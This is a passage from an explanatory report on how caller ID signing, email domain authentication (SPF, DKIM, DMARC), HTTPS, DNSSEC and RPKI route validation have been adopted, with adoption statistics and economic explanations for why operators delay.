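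By July 2026, about eight years after the standard came out, caller ID authentication covered more than half of calls but far fewer than half of carriers. IP carriers have had to check signatures since the same deadlines, but neither series measures how many do so or how many act on the result. Blocking unsigned calls is not yet normal practice.

### Sending the signature by another route

If older links drop the signature, carriers can send the signed token separately over the internet. In this out-of-band method, the originating carrier posts the token to a server as it places the call, and the receiving carrier looks up the call on a server and collects the token. The method works with any number of older links between the two carriers, because the token never passes over them.

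In the 2021 version of ATIS's standard for passing tokens through servers, the servers share tokens with one another, so the carriers at either end of a call can use different servers. In the December 2024 version, each pair of carriers that connect over an older link agrees on a server, and the token is lost unless every carrier with such a link on the route takes part. A third ATIS standard, the in-band method, puts some of the information into the older signalling. The older message cannot hold the carrier's proof of identity, so each pair of neighbouring carriers has to agree by contract to trust what the other sends.

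The FCC proposed in 2025 that two of these three methods were ready for carriers to use. Two vendors, TransNexus and TelcoBridges, told the FCC that installation can take as little as a few days. TransNexus also said that about fifty of its customers had the out-of-band method switched on.

Established carriers have resisted a requirement. The cable industry's trade association argued that it would be counterproductive, because companies that had just paid to patch their old equipment would have less reason to replace it. ATIS, which wrote the standards, warned the FCC in October 2025 that "standards are not a proxy for regulations". The case for a requirement depends on how long the old equipment will last, since the patch would waste money if the equipment were going to disappear within two or three years. The 2020 rules relied on carriers converting in their own time, and by 2025 enough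 old links remained for the FCC to propose a mandate, though carriers could still choose to convert instead.

### Calling the number back

Another way to authenticate caller ID is a challenge-and-response check, which needs no signatures or certificates. When a call comes in, the receiving phone places a second call to the number on the display and sends a short code. If the call really came from that number, the phone there recognises the code and returns it. If a fraudster has forged the number, the second call reaches the real owner's phone, which isn't making a call, and the check fails.

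Researchers at the University of Warwick have built prototypes of a caller ID authentication system for internet, mobile and landline phones. It uses only ordinary calls, so it would work over any mixture of old and new equipment. It also doesn't rely on carriers to vouch for calls, which avoids the question of which carriers to trust.

But both phones need the software, so the first people to install it gain little, and the recipient must wait a few seconds for the second call before trusting the first. It also rejects some legitimate callers who display a number other than their own. A doctor who rings from a mobile phone and displays the surgery's number would fail the check, because the second call would go to the surgery, unless the surgery's switchboard knew about the doctor's call.

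### Canada, France and the United Kingdom

Canada adopted the same system, and its regulator required carriers to sign and check calls on their IP networks from 30 November 2021. The shared standard alone did not make the two countries' signatures work across the border. According to the STI-GA, its technical committee and iconectiv spent 2025 working out how to check US signatures automatically on calls that end in Canada and elsewhere, and expected to release the result early in 2026. The STI-GA will also run background checks on any foreign authority before accepting its signatures.

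A French law of July 2020 made carriers responsible for authenticating French numbers, and since October 2024, about four years later, they have had to cut off calls that fail the check. The United States was still proposing this step more than six years after the TRACED Act.

Ofcom, the UK regulator, consulted on a similar system in 2023 and decided in February 2024 not to require it for the time being. It has instead relied on measures such as having carriers block calls from abroad that display UK landline numbers. This blocking needs no signatures and works on old equipment, because a carrier can see that a call comes from another country, but it doesn't stop calls made within the UK from displaying forged numbers. The UK's old landline network is due to close in January 2027, which will remove one of the obstacles that held back signing in the United States.

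### Whether robocalls fell

Robocalls do not seem to have become less common. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, counted about 50 billion robocalls to Americans in 2021, when large carriers had to start signing calls, and about 53 billion in 2024. The FCC cites YouMail's estimate of 14.2 a month per person for early 2025. Telecompetitor's *FCC Takes Aim at Third Parties in the STIR/SHAKEN Caller ID Framework* gives a consistent total of almost 4.9 billion for October 2024. These totals include calls people want, such as appointment reminders, so they measure fraud imperfectly.

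ScamVerify, a vendor, claims instead in a post that signing nearly halved robocalls in 2022 and 2023, and that they then rose again to a four-year high of 29.6 billion in 2025. Its totals are only about half of YouMail's, and it offers no evidence that signing caused the drop.

Signing may have had some effect even though the number of robocalls stayed flat, since it might otherwise have grown. But a large fall was never likely, because robocallers can obtain numbers legitimately and have every call signed.

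The grades are still of some use. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-graded calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of B-graded calls and 7.8% of C-graded calls. However, the ten carriers with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

Signatures have also made it easier to find the carrier responsible for a bad call. Investigators used to ask each carrier on the route in turn where the call had come from, but a signature from the originating carrier lets them start with that carrier. ZipDX told the FCC that the originating carrier had signed the call in about 65% of these investigations.

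## Email: two decades of domain authentication records

Checks on an email sender's domain are much older than signed phone calls. Domain owners publish the records used in these checks in the DNS, where anyone can look them up, and researchers have been counting them since at least 2014.

### A forged message from a bank

When a fraudster sends a message whose "From" line shows a bank's real domain, the receiving server can check it using SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

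Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a bank publishes a DNS record listing the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the sending computer's network address is on that list. But the receiving server looks up the domain in the envelope return address and ignores the "From" line that the reader sees. A fraudster can therefore pass the check by using a return address at their own domain, with an SPF record listing their own server, while showing the bank's domain in the "From" line.

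With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the bank's server digitally signs the body of the message and some of its header lines, including "From". It attaches the signature, the signing domain and a label called a selector. The receiving server uses the domain and selector to find the public key in the DNS. The fraudster can't produce the bank's signature but can leave it out. *The Evolution of DNS-based Email Authentication* (Tatang, Zettl and Holz, 2021) points out that a receiver then can't tell whether the bank doesn't sign its mail or the message is a forgery. The fraudster could also sign with their own domain, and the signature would be valid.

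DMARC deals with both tricks by comparing domains. The receiving server takes the domain from the "From" line and looks up that domain's DMARC record in the DNS. The message passes if either SPF or DKIM succeeded for a matching domain, and subdomains of the same organisation normally count as a match. In this example, SPF succeeded only for the fraudster's domain, and any DKIM signature belongs to the fraudster too, so the message fails. If the bank has no DMARC record, the server can't run this check.

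### None, quarantine and reject

In its DMARC record, the bank also states how it would like receivers to treat messages that fail. It has three options.

"None" means the bank expresses no preference. Herr and Levine forbid receivers to change how they handle mail because of a "none" policy, so the forged message reaches the inbox unless a spam filter catches it for another reason. "Quarantine" means the bank considers failing messages suspicious, and receivers usually put them in the spam folder. "Reject" means the bank considers a failure a clear sign of misuse, and the receiving server can refuse the message.

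"None" is still useful as a first step, because the owner can ask for reports by including an address in the record. Participating receivers then send a regular summary, usually daily, of which servers sent mail in the domain's name and whether it passed. The bank might discover that the company sending its newsletters doesn't sign them properly, and fix that before asking receivers to reject mail. Herr and Levine warn that an owner may need many months of reports to be sure that all its genuine mail passes. A "none" record without a reporting address blocks nothing and gives the owner no information.

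### Why genuine mail fails the checks

Many universities give graduates an address that forwards mail to their real mailbox. If a graduate gives a bank this address, the bank's messages reach the mailbox from the university's server, which isn't on the bank's SPF list, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature usually still verifies because the university hasn't changed the message. For this reason, the revised DMARC standard requires domain owners who choose "reject" to sign their mail with DKIM and not rely on SPF alone.

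Mailing lists cause more trouble. A list often adds a footer or a subject tag, which breaks the author's DKIM signature. It usually also substitutes its own return address, so SPF passes for the list's domain rather than the author's. DMARC then fails, and if the author's domain has a "reject" policy, other subscribers' servers may refuse the message. The list software may then treat those subscribers' addresses as no longer valid and remove them from the list.

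Mailing list software now gets around this by changing the "From" line, often to the list's own address. The message gets through, but readers no longer see the author's real address there. Herr and Levine call these workarounds "far from ideal", but say that list operators accept them as unavoidable.

Owners know about these failures, and some hold back because of them. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) found, by asking email administrators about slow adoption, that DKIM's sensitivity to small changes discouraged them from deploying DMARC. Such fears persist. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, an article about a daily count of email records, drew a comment from a reader who runs mail servers for family members. The reader wrote that Google already marked much of their mail as spam and that a "quarantine" policy might make things worse.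 Berezin replied that the policy was safer than it felt, and that only mailing list traffic would really suffer.

A "none" policy is a reasonable long-term choice for some domain owners. Herr and Levine advise against "reject" for any domain whose users might post to mailing lists. Tatang and colleagues examined 25 popular email providers and found that 14 used DMARC, eight of which, including Gmail, had a "none" policy. A bank that only sends notices to its customers has much less reason to keep "none".

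### Counting the records

Researchers can count these records without help from the domain owners. They take a list of popular domains, usually the Tranco ranking of websites, and query the DNS for each one.

*The Evolution of Email Authentication*, a timeline by dmarcian, which sells DMARC services, dates the first SPF draft to 2003 and the DKIM standard to 2007. That year, Yahoo started using SPF and the predecessor of DKIM to block forged PayPal mail. PayPal then organised the effort that led to the first public DMARC draft in 2012.

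*Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2023) compiles the SPF counts up to 2023. The early and 2025 DMARC figures come from earlier studies that *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues) reviews. The 2020 DMARC figure comes from Tatang and colleagues, and the 2023 figure comes from the *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) by EasyDMARC, another vendor.

| Year | Domains with an SPF record | Domains with a DMARC record |
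|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 37% | under 5% |
| 2018 | 45% | under 5% |
| 2020 | 51% | 11% |
| 2022 | 54% | no figure |
| 2023 | 60% | 29% |
| 2025 | no figure | about 50% |
| July 2026 | 62% | 46% |

The apparent fall in DMARC use after 2025 probably comes from how the scans were done, since they use different lists and methods and can differ by several points. EasyDMARC put the share at 52% in early 2026, and Berezin made the July 2026 count.

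SPF took about 17 years to reach half of popular domains, and DMARC took 13 or 14. SPF adoption has risen by less than a percentage point a year since 2023, so it seems to have plateaued at a little over 60%. Many published SPF lists are so broad that they give little protection.

Receivers may have moved much faster than domain owners. dmarcian says that DMARC covered about 60% of the world's consumer inboxes in 2012, the year of the standard's first draft. It gives no source, but the figure is plausible because a few companies run most consumer mailboxes. Business mail has become concentrated too. Berezin found that Google and Microsoft now receive the mail for 38.6% of the popular domains that accept mail. A few large companies can therefore turn on checking for much of the world's email, while hundreds of thousands of domain owners have to publish their own records.

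### What the scans miss

DNS scans can't show whether a receiving server checks anything or acts on the result. They also miss most DKIM use, because a researcher can't look up a key without knowing its selector. Tatang and colleagues collected selectors from about a million messages in the Linux developers' mailing list archive and used patterns in them to generate 3,498 guesses. They found keys for about 13% of domains, a lower bound on DKIM use. About 35% of the collected emails were signed, although the senders were an unusually technical group.

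A scan counts every domain once, however much mail it sends. Only about 659,000 of the top million domains in Berezin's data have a mail server for incoming messages. If all the DMARC records belonged to those domains, 70% of them would have one, compared with 46% of the full million. The true figure must be lower than 70%, because some owners publish records for domains that handle no mail. They have good reason to, since fraudsters can forge those domains too, and a "reject" policy can't block any genuine messages from them.

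Another way to measure adoption is to count the DMARC records in a large feed of DNS lookups. Jones (2021), writing for the industry group dmarc.org, reported 3.46 million valid records in mid-2021, up 28% in six months. This count includes domains that aren't on lists of popular sites. But it doesn't show what share of all domains have a record, and the total can jump when one registrar publishes records for all its customers.

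### Publishing without enforcing

In July 2026, Berezin found DMARC records for 458,467 of the top million domains. Only 46.9% of these domains, about 215,000 or just over a fifth of the list, had policies requesting quarantine or rejection of all failing mail.

The share had also fallen by 0.44 points in 30 days. New records may explain the fall, since most start at "none" and so lower the share even if no owner weakens a policy. Many owners seem to leave their records at "none". The most common record in the scan contains only a version number and "none", with no address for reports. It is published, with or without a final semicolon, by 90,746 domains, about a fifth of those with a record. Such a record is enough to meet the rules that Google and Yahoo introduced for bulk senders in 2024.

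The gap is wider among less popular domains. The next table adds a scan by the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the open internet, and one from *Email Authentication 2026* (2026), a page by the vendor DMARCguard. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Domains scanned | Date | Publish a DMARC record | Publishers that enforce | All domains that enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
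| Top 100,000 (Internet Society) | August 2026 | 58.1% | 64.0% | 37% |
| Top 1 million (Berezin) | July 2026 | 45.8% | 46.9% | 21% |
| Top 1.8 million (EasyDMARC) | Early 2026 | 52.1% | 44% | 23% |
| 5.5 million (DMARCguard) | Early 2026 | 30.4% | 42.0% | 13% |

The largest companies are far ahead of all these groups. EasyDMARC found that 95% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had valid records in early 2026, and more than 80% enforced them. A fraudster who forges the exact domain of a large American bank will therefore usually face an enforcing policy. Forging a small supplier's domain will often work, and the fraudster can then use the supplier's name to try to redirect a payment.

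### How 100,000 domains changed over eight months

Länge and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany scanned the 100,000 most popular domains every day from April to December 2025 to see whether owners with a policy of "none" were moving toward enforcement, which a single snapshot can't show.

They sorted the valid records into eight classes, from 1A to 4B, by what should happen to a forged message and whether the owner receives reports. The table shows each class's share of all valid records at the start.

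| Class | Forged mail | A: no reports | B: reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrives as normal | 15.5% | 35.7% |
| 2 | Some goes to spam or bounces | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 3 | Goes to the spam folder or bounces | 3.3% | 17.0% |
| 4 | Bounces | 2.9% | 23.8% |

This method catches weak settings that simpler counts miss. An owner can set "reject" for the main domain but "none" for its subdomains, which lets a fraudster invent a subdomain, such as one starting with "support", and send mail from it. Such records fall in class 1. In April 2025, 16.1% of all the domains had "reject" as their main policy, but only 14.7% qualified for class 4.

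Over the eight months, 89% of domains stayed in the same class or remained without a record. The share with a record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%, and the share in 4B, the class the team recommends, rose from 13.1% to 14.8%. If 4B kept growing at that rate, it would include half of these domains in about 2039, 27 years after the first DMARC draft.

Of the 4,069 domains that went from no record to a valid one, 63% began in class 1, and half of those had no reporting address. Only 12% went straight to 4B. Among domains that moved into 4B and stayed there, about 37% came from 1B and about 37% from 3B, so some owners follow the recommended path from monitoring to enforcement.

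The team also found 185 domains that published a 3B record and later had none, and 159 that did the same with 4B. The scans can't show why, but the team suspects that too much genuine mail was failing the checks. Some of these reversals may be temporary faults, because the team also counted a domain as having no record when the DNS lookup failed.

The Internet Society's figure of 58.1% for August 2026 is slightly below the 58.4% the Karlsruhe team found the previous December. The two scans may have used different editions of the list or treated errors differently, which could hide some growth, but the figures are still a sign that publishing has slowed among the most popular domains. Enforcement is harder to compare. The Internet Society's 64% is well above the 47% of valid records that the Karlsruhe team placed in classes 3 and 4 in April 2025, but the team's stricter treatment of subdomains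 probably accounts for part of the difference.

### The revised DMARC standard and a successor to DKIM

The DMARC standard published in May 2026 (Herr and Levine) makes modest changes, and *Summary of Changes in DMARCbis* (Jones, 2025) lists most of them. Domain owners can no longer ask receivers to apply a policy to only a percentage of failing messages, an option the new version replaces with a simple test setting. Owners can now set a separate policy for subdomains that don't exist, so they can ask receivers to reject mail from an invented "support" subdomain. The working group considered removing SPF from DMARC but could not agree.

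Before the revision came out, Länge and colleagues expected it to have little effect in the near future because adoption had been so slow.

The revision does not solve the forwarding problem either. An earlier attempt, the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), lets a forwarder record and sign the results of the checks it ran. A final receiver that trusts the forwarder can then rely on those results. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) proposed in April to end the experiment and carry its lessons into DKIM2, a successor to DKIM. ARC is still formally an experiment. The working group's chair has suggested waiting for DKIM2 before deciding, according to *ARC is being retired* (Suped, 2026), a vendor's page updated in late November.

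With DKIM2, every server that passes a message on adds its own signature (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*). A server that alters the message also records how to undo the change. If a mailing list adds a footer, for example, the receiving server can remove it and then check the author's original signature. Each signature also covers the addresses used at that step, so a receiver can detect when someone resends a validly signed message to thousands of other people.

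DKIM2 is still a draft. The IETF approved the work in February 2025, according to CaptainDNS's *DKIM2*, and Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2025) posted a first specification that August. The working group's ninth revision is dated 1 November 2026. PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained* reports that no mailbox provider had deployed it as of August 2026.

Three engineers at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail wrote the draft. All three companies run mailbox services, so receivers may again be the first to adopt it. Mailing lists and forwarders would have to install new software too. Until they do, their messages will continue to fail the author's check, and receivers will have to keep accepting mail with the old signatures or none.

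## Websites, domain names and internet routes: three long-run records

Email authentication records took 13 to 17 years to reach half of popular domains. Engineers also retrofitted authentication to websites, domain names and internet routes, with very different results. Nearly every page that people load in Chrome now comes from a site whose domain name has been verified. About two thirds of internet routes have a matching signed record, but only about 7% of domain names are securely signed.

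### HTTPS: proving control of a website

Browsers fetch pages using a protocol called HTTP. HTTPS is the version that encrypts the connection and uses a certificate to authenticate the site. To get a certificate, a site's owner applies to a certificate authority, which sets a test that only someone who controls the site can pass, such as placing a particular file at a particular address on the site. When a browser connects, the site sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.

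If that check fails, the browser shows a full-page warning. But if a site offers only plain HTTP, the browser has nothing to check, and for most of the web's history it loaded the page without a warning. Anyone on the route, such as the person running a café's wifi, could read or change what the visitor saw.

Google has tracked the share of page loads in Chrome that use HTTPS for more than a decade. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, put it between 30% and 45% in 2015 and between 95% and 99% around 2020, and found little growth since. HTTPS was about twenty years old when its fast growth began.

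Counting page loads gives more weight to heavily visited sites, just as counting calls gives more weight to large carriers, so the share of websites that used HTTPS was probably lower than the share of page loads throughout.

### Why HTTPS use jumped after 2015

Until the mid-2010s, most site owners who wanted HTTPS had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to replace it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, gave certificates away and let web servers request, install and renew them automatically. Hosting companies could then turn on HTTPS for all their customers at once, and many small sites got it without their owners doing anything.

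Google gave site owners reasons to adopt HTTPS. In August 2014 its search engine began ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher. In January 2017 Chrome began labeling plain HTTP pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all HTTP pages. Browser makers also limited some new features, including a faster version of HTTP, to sites with HTTPS.

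These changes overlapped, so the curve can't show how much each one contributed. The search ranking change can't have been enough alone, because most page loads still used plain HTTP a year later. The label didn't reach every HTTP page until 2018, well into the rise. Google had announced its plans in 2016, though, and some owners probably switched to HTTPS early. Free certificates fit the timing best. They also made the label easier to justify, since the owner of a small site could remove it without paying.

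### Chrome's warning before plain HTTP

Most of the plain HTTP that remains goes to private sites, such as the settings page of a home router at the address 192.168.0.1. Millions of routers use that address, so no authority can confirm who owns it. When Thompson and colleagues left private sites out, the HTTPS share rose from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux, from 95% to 98% on Windows, and to over 99% on Android and Mac.

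Many of the remaining public sites used HTTP only for an instant redirect to HTTPS that visitors never notice. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. Many of them could have switched without much difficulty but had not got round to it.

In October 2025 Google said that a year later Chrome would start asking all users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. On 21 October 2026 DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the warning was on by default for everyone. Google had offered it as an option since 2022, and had turned it on earlier in 2026 for the more than a billion people using Chrome's enhanced protection.

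The old label was a weak defence because people often overlooked it and it never appeared during an instant redirect. It also appeared only after the page had loaded, when an attacker might already have read or changed the data, whereas the new warning appears before the browser connects.

Chrome asks permission before opening an insecure site, and asks again about that site only if the user has not visited it for at least two weeks. It does not ask about private sites. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*). Google says no other browser yet shows these warnings to all users by default. People can still click through the warnings or turn them off, so Chrome continues to accept unauthenticated sites. Such a warning would have been unworkable in 2015, when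 it could have applied to more than half of page loads.

Browser makers can also force changes on sites that already have certificates. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), posted on 3 December, gives site owners 102 days, until 15 March 2027, to replace any certificate that depends on a certificate authority's ECDSA P-256 key. Visitors to sites that miss the deadline will see a full-page warning. Google is hurrying the web towards cryptography that can resist quantum computers. Such a short deadline is feasible partly because so many sites now renew their certificates automatically.

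### DNSSEC: signed answers to name lookups

To connect to a bank's website, a browser needs the site's network address. It gets this from a resolver, a computer usually run by the internet provider, which looks the name up in the DNS. An attacker who forges the answer can send the customer to a different machine.

With DNSSEC, the bank signs its DNS records. If its domain ends in .com, the company that runs .com publishes and signs a fingerprint of the bank's public key. The root zone, at the top of the DNS, contains a signed fingerprint of .com's key. Resolvers come with the root's public key, so they can check each signature from the root down to the bank's address.

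The IETF published the current version of the DNSSEC standard in 2005, and the root zone has had signatures since 2010. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) gives a validation rate of 36% for 2025, meaning that roughly that share of lookups went through a resolver that verifies signatures whenever a domain has them. It gives a secure delegation rate of 7% for the same year, which covers domains that have signed their records and have a key fingerprint in the zone above.

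A lookup is protected only if both conditions hold. If the two were unrelated, about 2.5% of lookups would be protected (0.36 × 0.07). The real share could be higher or lower, because some domains get far more lookups than others.

Some countries have only part of the system in place. In Ghana, about 99% of measured users can validate signatures, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana*, but the country's .gh zone is unsigned, so there is no chain of trust from the root to any name under it. Pakistan has now signed its .pk zone, but CircleID's *Pakistan’s .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates* reports that an October 2026 scan of 158,561 domains found only one that fully validated. Another 1,230 had signed their records, but their key fingerprints were missing from the .pk zone, so resolvers treated them as unsigned.

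### How one wrong key takes a site offline

Suppose a shop moves its domain to a new DNS provider. The new provider signs the shop's records with a new key, but nobody updates the key's fingerprint in the .com zone. Resolvers that check signatures can't distinguish this mistake from an attack, so they withhold the shop's address, as one operator's resolvers did with nasa.gov's.

The shop's website and email stop working for about a third of its customers. The fault is hard to diagnose because the rest notice nothing. The affected customers have no warning to click through, as they would on a site without HTTPS. Correcting the fingerprint does not end the outage immediately, because resolvers keep a copy of the old one, often for a day.

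New IETF guidelines described by APNIC would reduce both risks. Under these guidelines, registries, the companies that run zones such as .com, should refuse any update that would break a domain. After each change, resolvers should keep their copy of the changed record for only five to fifteen minutes, so that the owner can quickly undo a mistake.

### Why so few domains are signed

In *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* (2024), Edward Lewis, who helped design DNSSEC in the 1990s, blames the design. He writes that the designers expected domain owners to adopt it first and the root zone to sign last. The opposite happened. More than 90% of zones at the root and top level are signed, but fewer than 10% of the domains below them are.

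The designers also assumed that no computer connected to the internet was safe enough to hold a private key. Every answer therefore had to be signed in advance, including the answer that a name does not exist, which made the protocol more complicated. They gave each domain two keys so that owners could change one without contacting the zone above, but this doubled the number of keys to manage. The operators who tested the early versions were expert enough to work around such problems, and Lewis thinks this made the designers overconfident.

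Others think DNSSEC's design is now good enough. CircleID's *Common Beliefs About DNSSEC Put to the Test* (2026) argues that DNSSEC's poor reputation dates from its troubled early years. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* attributes DNSSEC's problems to routine work, such as changing keys and coordinating with registrars, the companies that sell domain names.

Ignorance is unlikely to be the main cause of DNSSEC's low use. Registrars accredited by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, must offer DNSSEC to their customers, so they know about it. Yet CircleID's *Registrars Must Offer DNSSEC* found that only 9.46% of 698 registrars used it on their own domains. Lewis similarly argues that many operators know DNSSEC well and have reasons for not using it.

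Automation could remove much of the routine work, as Let's Encrypt did for certificates. A domain's DNS provider publishes a signed notice of its new key, and the registry reads the notice and automatically updates the key's fingerprint. The registries for Switzerland (.ch), Czechia (.cz) and Sweden (.se), among others, already do this. But .com, which has 159.4 million domains, or 42% of the world's total, can't use automation until ICANN approves it. ICANN's advisers had asked for clearer operating rules first, and the IETF has now published guidelines. Some registries, including the Dutch one, have also paid registrars to sign domains.

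Changing the root key is slow too, because every resolver that checks signatures depends on it and no one has a full list of them. IANA, the office that manages the root zone, says in *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* that the new key appeared in the zone on 11 January 2025. Most resolvers can learn a new key automatically by watching for it over a period. The switch came 21 months later, on 11 October 2026. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, says in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that ICANN reported the switch went as planned but affected some systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027.

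### RPKI: who may announce an address

The internet is made up of about 80,000 networks, run by telecoms companies, universities, cloud providers and others. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbours pass this on. The protocol they use, BGP, has no built-in way to check that a network is entitled to a block.

In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route to some of YouTube's addresses. Its provider passed the announcement on, and for about two hours YouTube traffic from around the world went to Pakistan, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026).

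The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of an address block publish a signed record that names the network allowed to announce the block and limits how finely that network may divide it. In route origin validation, a network checks each announcement it receives against these records. NIST's *Validation Results of Unique IPv4 Prefix/Origin Pairs using Global RPKI*, a monitor run by the US standards agency, applies the same test. It labels a route "valid" if it matches a record, "invalid" if a record covers the block but doesn't match, and "not found" if no record covers the block.

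The five regional registries that hand out internet addresses began issuing RPKI certificates in 2011, and the IETF published the main standards in 2012. By May 2024, RPKI records covered half of the routes in IPv4, the older and still the most common type of internet address. NANOG, a North American association of network operators, reported in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* that the share was about 70% when measured by traffic.

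Growth has been faster since. In APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid in February 2026, 37.7% had no record and 2.0% were invalid. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* put coverage in July at 65.6% for IPv4 and 73.5% for IPv6, the newer type of address. IPinfo, which sells data about internet addresses, found that 70.3% of all routed blocks were valid in September 2026, up from 54.0% a year earlier.

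This pace may not last. The valid share, measured by IPv4 addresses, rose by about five points a year from 2023 to 2025 and then by 11.9 points, from 53.1% to 65.0%. China accounted for almost 60% of that last gain, and the rest of the world again added about five points.

### Signing ahead of enforcement

Networks that drop invalid routes still have to accept routes with no record, which made up more than a third of IPv4 routes in February 2026. An attacker can therefore still hijack any address block whose holder has published no record.

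By APNIC's measurements, 26.6% of the internet rejected invalid routes in February 2026. The rate was 61.3% in North America, 35.3% in the registry region that includes Europe, and 13.2% in the Asia-Pacific. Operators tend to publish records first because the risk is low. They put off filtering because they fear dropping genuine traffic.

IPinfo's results suggest much stronger enforcement. IPinfo counted how many of the routers that feed two public archives had seen each route. A typical valid route reached 596 routers and a typical route with no record reached 595, but a typical invalid route reached only two.

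This contrast probably exaggerates the effect of filtering, since some invalid routes are local mistakes that would not have spread far anyway. Routes from the Italian operator WIND TRE are a fairer test. Under its own records, 34 of its routes are invalid, mostly because they divide a block too finely or come from the wrong one of its two networks. None of them reached more than 77 routers, while the valid blocks around them reached about 617. Filtering seems to have stopped most, but not all, of their spread.

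A few large carriers can have a big effect, because a route they drop may never reach the smaller networks that depend on them. IPinfo reports that Sparkle, a global carrier, began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026, joining Deutsche Telekom, Bell Canada and others.

### Checking the whole path

Origin validation covers only the network listed as the start of a route, so an attacker can pass the check by forging a path that starts at the rightful network. It also misses leaks, in which a network passes on a route it should not have shared.

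BGPsec, which the IETF published in 2017, was meant to authenticate the whole path. Each network signs the announcement before passing it on, so a router can verify every step. But if one network on the path doesn't take part, the next receives the announcement without signatures, much as one old link removes the signature from a phone call. Routers also have to do far more computation. No major network is known to use BGPsec for live traffic.

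Engineers are now trying a lighter method, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), in which each network publishes one signed list of the providers it buys connections from. Cogent, one of the largest carriers, has declared that it has no providers. If a small company accidentally passes Cogent's routes to another carrier, the path makes the company look like Cogent's provider, which contradicts Cogent's record. Any network that checks ASPA can therefore reject the path. A missing record counts as unknown and is not a reason to reject a route, so early adopters don't lose traffic.

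The number of networks publishing ASPA records rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, according to Job Snijders's annual review for APNIC (2026). Registries had only just begun to support them, Europe's in 2025 and North America's by January 2026. By 16 November 2026, 4,136 networks had published them, about 5% of the total (Zhang, 2026, *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*). The verification standard was still a draft. About 90 new records had appeared in the previous week, and at that pace half of all networks would have one in about 2034.

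The number of records is a poor measure of how much protection they give. Of the 70 networks that had declared they have no providers, seven are large carriers that each appeared in paths to about 80% of the world's address blocks, and 53 appeared in no path at all. Nine of the 15 networks most often listed as providers had published no record of their own, including Hurricane Electric, which 621 networks list.

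### Why the three moved at different speeds

The table applies the five dates from the start of the report to each system.

| | HTTPS | DNSSEC | RPKI origin records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard published | Mid-1990s | 2005 | 2012 |
| Half of senders signing | About 2016, by page loads | Not reached (7% of domains in 2025) | 2024, by IPv4 routes |
| Half of receivers checking | From early on, in browsers | Not reached (36% in 2025) | Not reached (about 27% in February 2026) |
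| Failures blocked | Bad certificates long ago; a warning for missing HTTPS since October 2026 | Only by resolvers that check | By some large carriers |
| Plateau reached | About 2020, at 95% to 99% | Still rising very slowly | Not yet |

HTTPS is the only one of the three that ordinary users can see. A shop has an immediate reason to fix its site if customers see "Not secure" beside its name. Shoppers can't tell whether a domain is signed or a route is valid, so a company gets no visible credit for adopting DNSSEC or RPKI, and users notice these systems mainly when something breaks.

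HTTPS also needed less coordination. Site owners could get a certificate without asking their registrar or waiting for other sites, and a handful of browser makers controlled how certificates were checked. RPKI needs many address holders to publish records, but each deals with only one of five registries, and a few dozen large carriers can do much of the filtering. DNSSEC often requires a domain's owner, DNS provider, registrar and registry to act together. Automation would spare them this work, but for .com it needs ICANN's approval.

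Mistakes do the most damage in DNSSEC, where one outdated fingerprint can take down a company's website and email together. An expired HTTPS certificate also drives visitors away, but the owner can usually replace it within minutes. In RPKI, a mistaken record can make a network's own route invalid, but traffic may still arrive if a wider, valid block covers the same addresses, as in WIND TRE's case. An operator that turns on filtering risks cutting its customers off from a site because of someone else's mistake.

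## Why operators delay: economic models and operators' own reasons

HTTPS now protects nearly every page load, while DNSSEC has reached only 7% of domains. Economic models try to explain why some security protocols spread and others stall. In these models, each operator compares a protocol's cost with its own gain, and a protocol that would benefit everyone can fail because nobody gains by going first. The reasons operators give in interviews, surveys and regulatory filings support parts of the models, but operators also describe obstacles that the models leave out. Some phone carriers also earn money from illegal calls, which gives them a reason to delay that they are unlikely to volunteer.

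### A product that gains value as others adopt it

Ozment and Schechter (2006) argue in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* that security protocols, like fax machines, become more useful as more people adopt them. In their model, each user pays a fixed cost to adopt, decides independently, and waits until the benefit exceeds the cost. If the first few adopters would lose money, nobody starts, even if everyone would be better off once all had adopted.

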